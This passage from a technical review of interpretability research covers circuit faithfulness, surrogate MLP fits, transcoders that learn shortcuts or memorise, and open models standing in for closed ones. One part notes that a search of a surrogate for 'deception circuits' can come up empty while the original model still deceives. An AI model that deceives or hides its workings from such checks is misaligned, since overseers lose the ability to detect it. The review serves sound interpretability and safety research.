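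One task listed objects in boxes and asked what a particular box contained. A circuit extracted using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions, where 1 means it matches the full model. It scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

A high score doesn't prove that a circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and extracted a single circuit, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits extracted from one task alone scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections came from at least one of the two separate circuits, so it looks more like a combination of two mechanisms than one general method.

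Two circuits that look different can still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with common words broadly worked on rare words, and vice versa. Even repeated runs with the same kind of words gave different circuits. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small networks that used two, and the tests distinguished them.

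The two results are compatible, because a change in word frequency may leave the model's method unchanged while a change in the form of the question alters it. They suggest comparing circuits by how they behave on each other's inputs, since comparing their diagrams can mislead. But the behaviour also has to come from the circuit itself. Many evaluations keep all outgoing connections from each component in the circuit, including connections the circuit leaves out. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

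### Searching for the worst case

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew ordinary inputs at random and examined those on which the circuit and the original model disagreed most. Their method shows roughly how common bad failures are, and it uses only sentences that somebody might write. An attacker or an optimisation algorithm would instead keep changing an input to increase the disagreement. This can find much worse failures that no reasonable sample would contain, but it cannot show how often they occur. The resulting inputs may also have little to do with the task.

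A more thorough approach is to prove that no bad input exists within a region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a circuit $f_C$ and its network $f_G$ to satisfy

$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ within distance } \epsilon \text{ of a chosen input.}$$

One method joins the network and the circuit into a larger network with a shared input, then uses verification software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. On four sets of images, circuits chosen by sampling met this standard in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. Circuits built with the verifier met it every time, by design. For handwritten digits, they needed only slightly more neurons, an average of 15.8 instead of 12.6, but took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second. The method has so far worked only on small image networks.

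For text, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) used a solver that either proves a claim about a circuit for a fixed list of prompts or returns a counterexample. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, small circuits were repeatedly almost right, but not exact, beyond the prompts used to find them. On a bracket-matching task, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads. Somani verified a three-connection circuit for closing quotation marks on 1,280 prompts, but he had to replace some of the model's heads with short programs and adjust how the model used them. The proof is therefore about the rebuilt model.

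Requiring agreement in the worst case can also be too strict, depending on what the adversary may change. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) considers an adversary who chooses which supposedly inactive parts of a network to remove. Suppose 100 such parts each add noise to the output, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. The noise cancels out, so removing all 100 parts changes nothing. An adversary who removes only the negative ones shifts the output by 5, even though the explanation was right that none of the parts matters to the task.

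Such a choice of parts to remove has to fit the noise on one input, and the same parts would contribute different noise on other inputs. The paper therefore favours looking for a single set of removals that changes the network's behaviour on many inputs, which is more likely to reveal a systematic fault in the explanation. Belrose and Rigg's attack on the digit network similarly removed the same ten patterns from every image.

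## Do replacement layers compute what a language model's own layers compute?

Belrose and Rigg proposed trying their polynomial fits on the MLP layers of language models. Three studies from 2026 measured how well simple formulas reproduce these layers. The studies fitted the formulas to recorded inputs and outputs instead of deriving them from the weights, so their results don't depend on the assumption that the inputs are Gaussian.

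### Linear and quadratic fits

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, calculated the best linear fit to each of the 12 MLP layers in three small models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a 160-million-parameter Llama model). The fits ranged from nearly perfect to poor, with no regular pattern. In GPT-2, $R^2$ was 0.996 for the third layer and 0.22 for the ninth. Pythia's layers have the same width and activation function as GPT-2's, but $R^2$ for the second layer was 0.45 in Pythia and 0.95 in GPT-2. A layer's linearity therefore depends on what the model learned, and we cannot predict it from the model's design. The scores changed little when Whipp switched the text from Wikipedia to *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles.

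Whipp also put each linear fit into the running model in place of the real layer. He measured the effect on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Layer replaced | $R^2$ of the linear fit | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, second | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Pythia, first | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia, second | 0.45 | 63 |
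| Llama, first | 0.96 | 76 |
| Llama, fourth | 0.98 | 40 |
| Llama, eleventh | 0.56 | 8.8 |

A good fit did not make a layer safe to replace. Replacing the Llama model's first layer nearly tripled its perplexity from about 41, even though the linear fit explained 96% of the variance. Whipp explains that all later layers build on the output of the early ones, so small errors at the start can do a lot of damage.

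The score is also part of the problem, because outputs that vary a lot dominate it. If one output has a variance of 99 and another has a variance of 1, a formula that fits the first perfectly but explains none of the variance in the second scores 0.99. Similarly, in GPT-2's third layer, the overall $R^2$ is 0.996, but the median $R^2$ of the 768 individual outputs is only 0.16.

Low scores can also mislead if the linear fit is trained instead of calculated exactly. A linear layer that Whipp trained to imitate GPT-2's second layer reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution scored 0.95.

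Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, found that many layers in larger models can be replaced with little increase in perplexity. In GPT-2 Large, replacing any one of the 36 MLP layers with a linear fit raised perplexity by at most 3.7%. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the smallest increase from replacing a layer was 1.9%, but replacing the first layer raised perplexity by 513%. A small increase does not prove that a layer is linear, because a layer that is far from linear can still have little effect on perplexity when replaced if it adds little to the model's running total.

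In a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, the linear fit made almost no difference to a typical prediction but a large difference to about one in twenty. Balogh listed 221 words and word fragments that seemed to need the real layer, then looked for them in other Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 he found there, only 47 still needed it. Whether the model needs the real layer depends on the context, so there is no simple way to describe the inputs on which the linear surrogate works.

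He also replaced five of GPT-2 Medium's 24 MLP layers at once, and the model performed no worse after he briefly retrained the rest of it. This shows that the model can do without those layers' nonlinearity, but it is weak evidence about what the layers originally computed, since the retrained parts may now compute it instead.

Whipp added a small quadratic term, made of products of inputs, to each linear fit, and the median gain in $R^2$ was below 0.01. But even a tiny change in the fit can greatly affect the model's output. In the Llama model's first layer, $R^2$ rose by only 0.002, while the increase in perplexity fell from 76 to 43.

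Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, fitted polynomials of degree two to seven to the part of each GPT-2 small layer that a linear fit misses. On the words where that part was largest, the polynomials explained at most 6% of it in the tenth layer and 26% in the last. He thinks these layers behave like switches, which smooth curves fit poorly. For example, one unit in the last layer was active for 0.4% of the words the layer handled almost linearly and 81% of those it handled least linearly.

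Both studies limited what their polynomials could express. A full quadratic has 295,296 squares and products for each output, far more than Whipp's small term could represent. Balogh first compressed the layer's input to 50 dimensions. A larger polynomial might do better, but these results are much worse than those on handwritten digits, where Belrose and Rigg's quadratic formula explained over 95% of the variance.

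Nobody seems to have used such a fit to work out a change to a prompt that should alter a language model's answer. The most linear layers would be the obvious place to start, although a high $R^2$ may reflect only one dominant output. The attack is also harder to build for text than for images. Belrose and Rigg could subtract a pattern from an image, but a prompt consists of whole words, so an attacker would have to find words that move the layer's input in the right direction.

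### Transcoders and the replacement model

A transcoder is still nonlinear, but people can read it more easily than the layer it replaces. Each of its features has an input pattern, which determines what the feature responds to, and an output pattern, which it adds to the model's running total. Dunefsky and colleagues show that this makes the links between layers easy to calculate. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ in a later layer is

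$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j),$$

where $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ on the current text, $d_i$ is its output pattern and $e_j$ is the input pattern of feature $j$. The product $d_i\cdot e_j$ does not depend on the text. If it is 0.5, feature $i$ always adds half its own activity to the input of feature $j$. In the original model, the link between two such features can run through thousands of neurons, and its strength changes with the text.

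Olah argues that researchers underestimated how much their claims changed when they adopted transcoders. Earlier sparse models described only what a network's internal activity contains, so any readable description that matched the activity was valid. A transcoder also describes how a layer turns its input into its output, and that description can be wrong even if every feature has a clear meaning and the outputs match.

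Replacing every MLP layer with transcoders, while keeping the original attention layers, gives a replacement model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues use. In an 18-layer language model, the full replacement produced the same next word as the original on only about half of the prompts.

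To study a particular prompt, researchers make the replacement match the original model exactly by copying the original's attention patterns for that prompt and adding a correction at each layer. This match isn't evidence that the transcoders are right, because the corrections make up for whatever the transcoders got wrong. The match also holds only for that prompt, so it doesn't show how the replacement would respond to a different one.

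### A unit that the network does not have

Olah built a toy model to show how a transcoder can match a layer by different means. The layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns nearly the right units, one for the positive part of each number and one for the negative part.

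Olah then made one list, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear again and again. At 5% of the data, the transcoder developed an additional unit that contributes

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b).$$

This unit responds when the input resembles $p$, and it outputs a multiple of $p$. The original layer has no similar unit and treats $p$ like any other list, so the transcoder has memorised something that the original did not.

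The unit appears because training rewards the transcoder for keeping few units active. The correct method needs three active units for $p$, one for each 1 in the list, whereas the memorising unit can handle the list by itself. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on how often $p$ appeared multiplied by how strongly training penalised active units.

A fidelity score would not reveal this. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$. For the list $p$, the product $p\cdot x$ is 3, so the unit's activity is 1 and its output is exactly right. If we lower the first number to 0.5, the original's first three outputs become 0.5, 1 and 1. The memorising unit alone would give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, because it handles the three numbers as a single pattern. In a trained transcoder, other units may correct some of this error.

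### Matching the slopes

The remedy that Olah tried uses the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers near $p$, the tables of the original layer and the memorising unit are

$$J_{\text{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{unit}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the original, each output depends only on its own input. In the surrogate, each output depends on all three inputs.

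Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two tables to the transcoder's training penalty. Here that difference is 6, one for each entry off the diagonal. Calculating the full tables for a large model would be very expensive, but there is a shortcut. If $v$ is a random direction whose entries are independent standard Gaussians, then

$$\mathbb{E}_v\big\|(J_{\text{layer}}-J_{\text{transcoder}})\,v\big\|^2=\big\|J_{\text{layer}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\big\|_F^2,$$

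where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared differences between all entries. It is therefore enough to nudge the input in random directions and compare how the two models respond.

In the toy model, this removed the memorising unit, but the units for the three numbers still differed slightly from the correct ones. The method trains a surrogate to match both the original's outputs and its responses to input changes, but it covers only very small changes to inputs like those in the training data.

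A transcoder can also satisfy the penalty without learning the right mechanism. For example, at $x=1$ the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x-99.99)$ has an activity of only 0.01 but a slope of 100. With an output weight of 0.01, it adds 1 to the transcoder's slope and only 0.0001 to its output. It would add very little to a sparsity penalty based on total activity. Olah observed this problem in transcoders and reduced it with a sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active units.

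A perfect match may also be the wrong goal. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts, switching those neurons on creates one strong response and perhaps nine weak ones. The weak responses are side effects of sharing neurons, so a transcoder that reproduced them exactly would be harder to read without better explaining what the layer is for. Olah therefore wants the Jacobians to match more closely, but not exactly. It is unclear how close the match should be, because a weak response could also be a real but rarely used part of the mechanism.

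Olah describes his results as very preliminary. They show that a transcoder can learn a mechanism the original model doesn't use, but not how often this happens in language models, where the true mechanism is unknown.

### A step that disappears

A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out a step that the original does take. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It computes

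$$(a\ \text{XOR}\ b)\ \text{AND}\ (c\ \text{XOR}\ d).$$

Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR means that the two inputs differ. The first layer has four units:

$$\begin{aligned}e&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f&=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g&=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h&=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).\end{aligned}$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. So $e+f$ is 1 exactly when $a$ and $b$ differ, and $g+h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer combines the results:

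$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

This is 1 if both pairs differ, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were active. Features in its first layer wrote the second layer's output directly. The eight features in use worked together as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four detected cases where one of the pairs did not differ.

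Anyone who read this transcoder would conclude that the network finds its answer in a single step. But when the researchers cut the connection between the network's two layers, it could no longer compute the answer. They also trained an ordinary transcoder for each layer. These also reconstructed everything perfectly, and the second one learned the network's real second step, reading only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

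This weakens one safeguard of layer-by-layer replacement. Olah had suggested that matching the original after every layer makes a different mechanism unlikely. The cross-layer transcoder matches after every layer, but its second-layer output doesn't have to come from anything its first layer produced.

### Why the penalty favours a shortcut

Cross-layer transcoders let features write to several layers because neighbouring layers often strengthen the same feature. A separate transcoder for each layer would list that feature many times, so using a single feature that writes to all of these layers makes the diagram much simpler.

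The trouble is that writing to more layers costs very little. In the version that Barez and colleagues describe, the penalty for one feature is proportional to

$$\tanh\Big(c\,z\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{\ell}\|d_\ell\|^2}\Big),$$

where $z$ is the feature's activity, $d_\ell$ is the pattern it writes to layer $\ell$, and $c$ is a constant. If a feature writes a pattern of length 1 to each of 16 layers, the square root is 4. Sixteen separate features would have a square root of 1 each, or 16 in total. The tanh function levels off at 1, which makes the single feature cheaper still. Other versions limit only the number of active features, so that writing to additional layers is free.

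When the answer is true, the original's method uses three active units in the XOR network, two for the pairs that differ and one for the AND. A lookup table needs one feature for the same input. Averaged over all 16 inputs, the original's method uses 1.25 active units, while a table with a separate feature for each of the 12 inputs that activate the original's units would use 0.75.

The trained transcoder used about two, more than either. A lookup table can incur a lower penalty than the real mechanism, but a faithful copy would have incurred a lower penalty than the table that training found. The training process may therefore be partly responsible.

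### Signs of the problem in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Nobody has a hand-written mechanism for a real language model to compare with the transcoder, so the researchers looked for consequences of the shortcut instead. If cross-layer transcoders shift computation into their early features, the first layer should have more active features than later ones.

In GPT-2 small, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same model with an otherwise matching set-up had similar numbers of active features across layers, so the uneven pattern was not simply a property of GPT-2.

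In Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, contributions to the predicted word were spread fairly evenly over the layers when traced with ordinary transcoders, but came almost entirely from the first two layers when traced with a cross-layer transcoder. This comparison is weaker than the one in GPT-2 because other teams had trained the transcoders separately, so differences in training could explain some of the gap.

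The two kinds of transcoder also gave different explanations of how Gemma completes a memorised text. The MIT software licence permits people to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies, and Gemma predicts "sell" correctly. In the ordinary transcoders, this word came from two groups of late features, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs in lists of such verbs. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb group. Its features connected mostly to the first two layers, which suggested that the model had simply memorised the phrase.

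To test whether the verb features mattered, the researchers suppressed them, and the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". Suppression had the same effect with an invented licence, which the model could not have memorized. The features were also active on 11 of 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 other prompts. This is good evidence that the model responds to something the cross-layer transcoder missed.

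This is still only one case. A critic pointed out that a transcoder can miss a feature without having a general tendency to skip steps. The researchers accept that, for the licence text, the ordinary transcoders could have added an intermediate step that the original model doesn't use. Olah's memorising unit shows that ordinary transcoders can also produce mechanisms that the original model doesn't have.

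### Does a skipped step matter if the outputs are right?

In an online discussion of the XOR network, one commenter suggested testing inputs other than 1 and −1, the only values the researchers had checked, to look for cases where the transcoder and the original network give very different outputs. The commenter argued that an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs.

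One of the researchers welcomed the test but replied that faithfulness is a stronger claim than matching outputs. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. As with the two sorting algorithms, no input would make their outputs differ. The researchers want a transcoder to show how the original model solves a task.

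We can try the test on two invented lookup tables. Write the four inputs as a list $x=(a,b,c,d)$, and let $s$ run over the four lists for which the answer is true. The tables compute the final answer in one step:

$$\text{Table A}=\sum_s\mathrm{ReLU}(s\cdot x-3),\qquad \text{Table B}=\tfrac12\sum_s\mathrm{ReLU}(s\cdot x-2).$$

If $x$ is one of the four true lists, $s\cdot x$ is 4 for that list and at most 0 for the others, so both tables return 1. For any other combination of 1s and −1s, $s\cdot x$ is never more than 2, so both return 0. Both tables are therefore right on all 16 original inputs. On other numbers, they can go wrong:

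| $(a,b,c,d)$ | Original | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1,1,-1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(0.75,-0.75,0.75,-0.75)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $(1.5,-1.5,0,0)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The test reveals errors in both tables, but with different inputs. Table A's errors are especially hard to find because it matches the original whenever all four numbers lie between −1 and 1, so even a million test inputs in that range would reveal none. The trained transcoder has different weights from either table, so its errors may occur on other inputs.

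Changing the network's internal activity is a more direct test. On the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, setting $e$ to 0 after the first layer has been computed changes the original's answer from 1 to 0. Both tables still give 1, because neither uses $e$ to compute its answer.

This supports the researchers' view that matching outputs, even on new inputs, is not enough to establish the mechanism. The commenter's standard is still reasonable for some purposes. Table A is sufficient for someone who only needs to predict the network's output for numbers between −1 and 1, but it would mislead someone who wanted to edit the network or monitor an intermediate result, such as whether $a$ and $b$ differ.

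The steps also matter for predictions. Nobody can test a language model on every prompt, so people have to rely on an explanation for prompts they haven't tried. There is more reason to expect a surrogate to be right on those prompts if it takes the same steps as the original than if it merely gave the same answers in a test.

### What a missing mechanism shows

The skipped step matters most when researchers search a surrogate for something dangerous and don't find it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a search for "deception circuits". Finding none in the surrogate doesn't show that the original has none, because the surrogate may produce the same outputs in another way. In the XOR network, a search of the transcoder's second layer would find no active features, although the original needs its second layer to answer.

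Failing to find a mechanism in the surrogate is stronger evidence that the original model lacks it when the surrogate would have been more likely to reveal it. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a model has some mechanism. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 7% if the surrogate would reveal the mechanism in 70% of the cases where it exists, but only to 17% if the surrogate would reveal it in 20% of those cases.

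Nobody knows how often surrogates reveal mechanisms such as deception. Researchers could estimate this by planting known mechanisms in models and counting how many the surrogates reveal, although planted mechanisms may be easier to find than natural ones.

Researchers also need to check mechanisms that do appear in a surrogate, because Olah's transcoder contained a unit that the original lacked. They can test such a mechanism by, for example, suppressing the corresponding activity in the original, but they can't do this when a search finds no mechanism, because they have no specific activity to suppress.

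### Newer remedies

The simplest proposal for cross-layer transcoders is to penalize features separately for each layer they write to. A feature that writes to 16 layers would then be penalized about as much as 16 features. The researchers who built the XOR network considered this the most promising option but had not tested it. A commenter who had tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers, and found the penalty harder to tune.

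Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers. This would prevent very long shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip a step within those layers.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features in a cross-layer transcoder vary by layer instead of giving every layer the same number. This alone does not remove the reason for shortcuts, since an active feature can still write to later layers. The paper evaluates circuits with scores from Ameisen and colleagues, which measure how much of a circuit runs through features and how much through error corrections. The XOR lookup table needs no corrections, so it would score very well.

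A transcoder with 32 active features can output only a weighted sum of 32 fixed patterns, which limits how closely it can match the original layer. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) replaces each MLP with a layer that chooses among tens of thousands of linear maps and uses only a few at a time. Each map is as large as the MLP's table of output weights, so it is far less restricted than a fixed pattern. In four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, these layers matched the originals better than transcoders with the same number of active parts. Oldfield and colleagues count a close match as some evidence of faithfulness. A closer match should reduce errors like those behind the 50% agreement rate, but it cannot rule out shortcuts, since the XOR transcoder used one even though its match was perfect.

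A stricter check mixes layers from the surrogate and the original model. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, used such mixtures both to train and to test their surrogate. They studied how a mathematics model had changed after further training to reason step by step. Their surrogate kept the MLP layers from before that training and added a transcoder to each one to supply the difference.

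During training, they passed the surrogate's internal activity at each layer through the rest of the reasoning model, and did the same in the other direction. Any effect on the final output counted as an error:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(y,\;M_{>\ell}(\hat h_\ell)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(y,\;\hat M_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the reasoning model's normal output, $h_\ell$ is its activity after layer $\ell$, and $M_{>\ell}$ is its remaining layers. Hats mark the surrogate's versions. When Hu and colleagues left this penalty out, the surrogate's internal activity still closely matched the original's, but swapping only some of the layers damaged the output much more. The average error in internal activity was small, but it did not reflect differences that affected the next layers.

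Mixing layers would also expose the XOR shortcut. If the original computed the first layer and the transcoder had to compute the second using only its second-layer features, none of those features would be active. The output would be the same for all 16 inputs, whether the answer was true or false.

Hu and colleagues then tested a prediction from their surrogate on the reasoning model. They traced words of hesitation, such as "wait", to 2.4% of the surrogate's features. Removing these features shortened the surrogate's answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four sets of problems. Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model also shortened its answers, and its accuracy fell only slightly. The explanation covers only what the additional training changed in the MLP layers. The surrogate still contains the old layers in full, and they are as hard to interpret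 as before.

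## Can an open model's explanation stand in for a closed model's?

Researchers need the original model's internal activity to fit a transcoder or extract a circuit. Companies keep this activity private for closed models such as GPT-4o, which outsiders can use only through an API, a service that accepts prompts and returns outputs. Outsiders therefore often study an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and hope that their findings also hold for closed ones. The open model is then the surrogate, although nobody fitted it to the original.

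Chlenski and colleagues tested this on eleven models from four families. They ran five open models themselves: Llama 3.1-8B and four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They treated the other six as closed and used them through APIs: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. Their main benchmark was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that the model must base its answer on.

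### A score that an API can provide

To find out how much a sentence matters, they needed a number for how strongly a model favours "true" over "false". A language model gives each possible next word $t$ a score $z\cdot u_t$, where $z$ is the model's final internal state and $u_t$ is a fixed list of weights for that word. Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the likeliest words, which are

$$\log P(t) = z\cdot u_t - C.$$

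The constant $C$ depends on the scores of all the words in the vocabulary, so nobody can work it out from a short list. But it is the same for every word, so it cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another:

$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z\cdot(u_{\text{true}}-u_{\text{false}}) = z\cdot v.$$

This difference is called the log-odds. If the API returns 60% for "true" and 30% for "false", $\ell$ is $\log 2$, or 0.69. An outsider can therefore measure a closed model's internal state along one direction, $v$, without seeing either $z$ or $v$. (In practice the match is approximate, because Chlenski and colleagues add up the probabilities of variants like "True" and "TRUE".)

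The method fails when a model gives one answer so much probability that the other isn't among the 19 words the API returns. Leaving these cases out removed about a quarter of the data for a typical pair that included GPT-4.1. The Claude and GPT-5 families also had to be excluded because their APIs return no log-probabilities.

### Four kinds of fidelity

Chlenski and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from each prompt and ran the model again. The sentence's attribution is the resulting change in log-odds, $\Delta\ell=\ell(\text{full prompt})-\ell(\text{prompt without the sentence})$. For a surrogate $S$ and an original $T$, they then calculated

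$$\begin{aligned}F_{\text{pred}}&=r^2(\ell_S,\ell_T), & F_{\text{attr}}&=r^2(\Delta\ell_S,\Delta\ell_T),\\ F_{\text{mech}}&=r^2(m_S,m_T), & F_{\text{cross}}&=r^2(m_S,\Delta\ell_T).\end{aligned}$$

Prediction fidelity compares the two models' answers, and attribution fidelity compares their responses to the same deletions. Mechanistic fidelity compares an internal measurement $m$, such as how much attention each model pays to a sentence. Cross-level fidelity tests whether that measurement in the open model predicts the closed model's attributions, as people who study an open model's internals hope.

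Here $r^2$ is the squared correlation. Unlike the $R^2$ of a fixed surrogate, it ignores differences in scale, which matters because GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30 while those of Llama 3.1-8B stay below 10.

| Comparison on BoolQ | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | 0.718 |
| Attribution fidelity, removing a sentence | 0.451 |
| Attribution fidelity, removing a single word | 0.168 |
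| Mechanistic fidelity, average attention | 0.904 |
| Cross-level fidelity, average attention | 0.002 |

Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in all 55 pairs of models. Its median was also higher on ANLI, where a model judges whether one statement follows from another, and on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. The same was true on WinoGrande, where a model fills a blank with one of two options, but both medians were low (0.224 for prediction and 0.152 for attribution).

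Chlenski and colleagues also replaced the instructions at the start of the prompt. Across ten alternative sets of instructions, average agreement on the answers to 400 ANLI questions rose from 0.385 to 0.480. But agreement on how far each answer shifted was only 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely on the answers (0.840) but hardly at all on the shifts (0.095).

### Same size, different direction

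Two models can reach the same answer for different reasons because the answer depends only on the total log-odds. Suppose one model gets 4 points from the first sentence of a passage and 1 from the second, while another gets 1 from the first and 4 from the second. Both total 5, so their answers match, but they rely mostly on different sentences.

Inside the model, removing a sentence moves the state $z$ by some amount $\Delta z$, and the attribution is

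$$\Delta\ell=\Delta z\cdot v=\|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the movement and $v$. If a deletion moves two models' states by 10 units each, $v$ has length 1, and the cosines are 0.2 and −0.1, the attributions are 2 and −1. The internal response is the same size in both models, but the sentence supports "true" in one and "false" in the other.

In the open models, the sizes of these movements agreed well (0.843), but the cosines agreed poorly (0.201). Most movements were almost at right angles to $v$, so even a large one could have little effect on the answer. Chlenski and colleagues suggest that training pushes models towards the same answers but constrains the rest of their internal activity less.

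Their own follow-up tests weaken this explanation in two ways. First, much of the agreement on size comes from the kind of text removed, since deleting an instruction changes every model's state a lot. For sentences in the passage alone, agreement on size falls to 0.599. Second, for those same sentences, the open models' attributions agree much better (0.394) than their cosines do (0.137), so poor agreement on direction does not by itself limit agreement on attributions. This can happen if the models agree about a few decisive sentences, which dominate the attribution score, but differ in direction on many that hardly matter.

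Attention is never negative, so it can't show whether a sentence counts for or against an answer. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the sign and compared attention with the size of the attributions, $r^2$ rose from 0.002 to 0.199 (0.136 for passage sentences). The size of the surrogate's internal movement correlated more strongly, with an $r^2$ of 0.425 for passage sentences. So an open model's internals can help predict how much a sentence matters to another model, but attention is a poor measure for this.

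*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) found the same ordering in 16 models, with a smaller gap. A model's attention had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the consensus of other model families, compared with 0.58 to 0.68 for three estimates of how much each word influences the model.

How well findings carry over may also depend on which layers they concern. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that different models' internal activity is similar before they settle on an answer (0.875 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match) and much less similar afterwards (0.274). It concludes that findings about how models process their input should carry over to other models, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. When Chlenski and colleagues compared their open models layer by layer, agreement on the size of the movements also fell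 towards the end, but agreement on attributions rose from almost nothing in the first half of the layers to about 0.40 in the last. A random direction in place of $v$ still gave 0.11 there, so about a quarter of that agreement has nothing to do with "true" and "false".

### The gap within one answer

Prediction fidelity looks high on BoolQ partly because models' log-odds differ greatly between questions whose answer is "true" and questions whose answer is "false". For example, two models could have log-odds that average 5 when the right answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false", with independent random variation of standard deviation 2 in each. If the two answers are equally common, the squared correlation between the models' log-odds is $(25/29)^2=0.74$, even though their log-odds are unrelated among questions with the same answer.

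Chlenski and colleagues therefore recalculated both scores on subsets of the questions.

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs where prediction is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Both models right, "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Both models right, "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

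The gap between how much models agree on answers and how much they agree on reasons nearly disappears among questions with the same answer. Where both models are right, it reverses, and they agree more about which sentences matter than about how confident to be. The overall gap therefore mostly reflects which answer the models choose, and its size depends on how the questions are pooled.

But the attribution scores barely change within one answer, and even the highest score in the table leaves over 40% of the variation in one model's attributions unexplained by the other's. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because pairs with higher prediction fidelity also tended to have higher attribution fidelity (a rank correlation of 0.94).

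### A floor and a ceiling for agreement

Some agreement on attributions doesn't depend on what a sentence means. For example, removing the question makes most models less sure of their answer. To measure such effects, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among pieces of text with the same role and position, in prompts where each model had given the same answer. Shuffling lowered $r^2$ from 0.451 to 0.175, so more than a third of it remained. For passage sentences, $r^2$ fell from 0.404 to 0.017, so almost all of that agreement depends on content.

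Random variation between runs could have made the models look less alike than they are. The open models gave exactly the same results each time, but the correlation between two runs was only 0.953 for GPT-4o and 0.958 for GPT-4.1. The highest $r^2$ that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could reach with each other is the product of these correlations, 0.913, and every other pair has a higher limit. Correcting for these limits raises the median attribution fidelity only from 0.451 to 0.455. Random variation also doesn't explain the low score for single words, because the open models' agreement fell just as sharply.

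A closed model can also change without notice. Gemini gave identical outputs in all five repeat runs, but its attributions had a correlation of only 0.925 with those from two months earlier. An explanation checked against a closed model may need checking again later.

### When Qwen can identify GPT-4o's evidence

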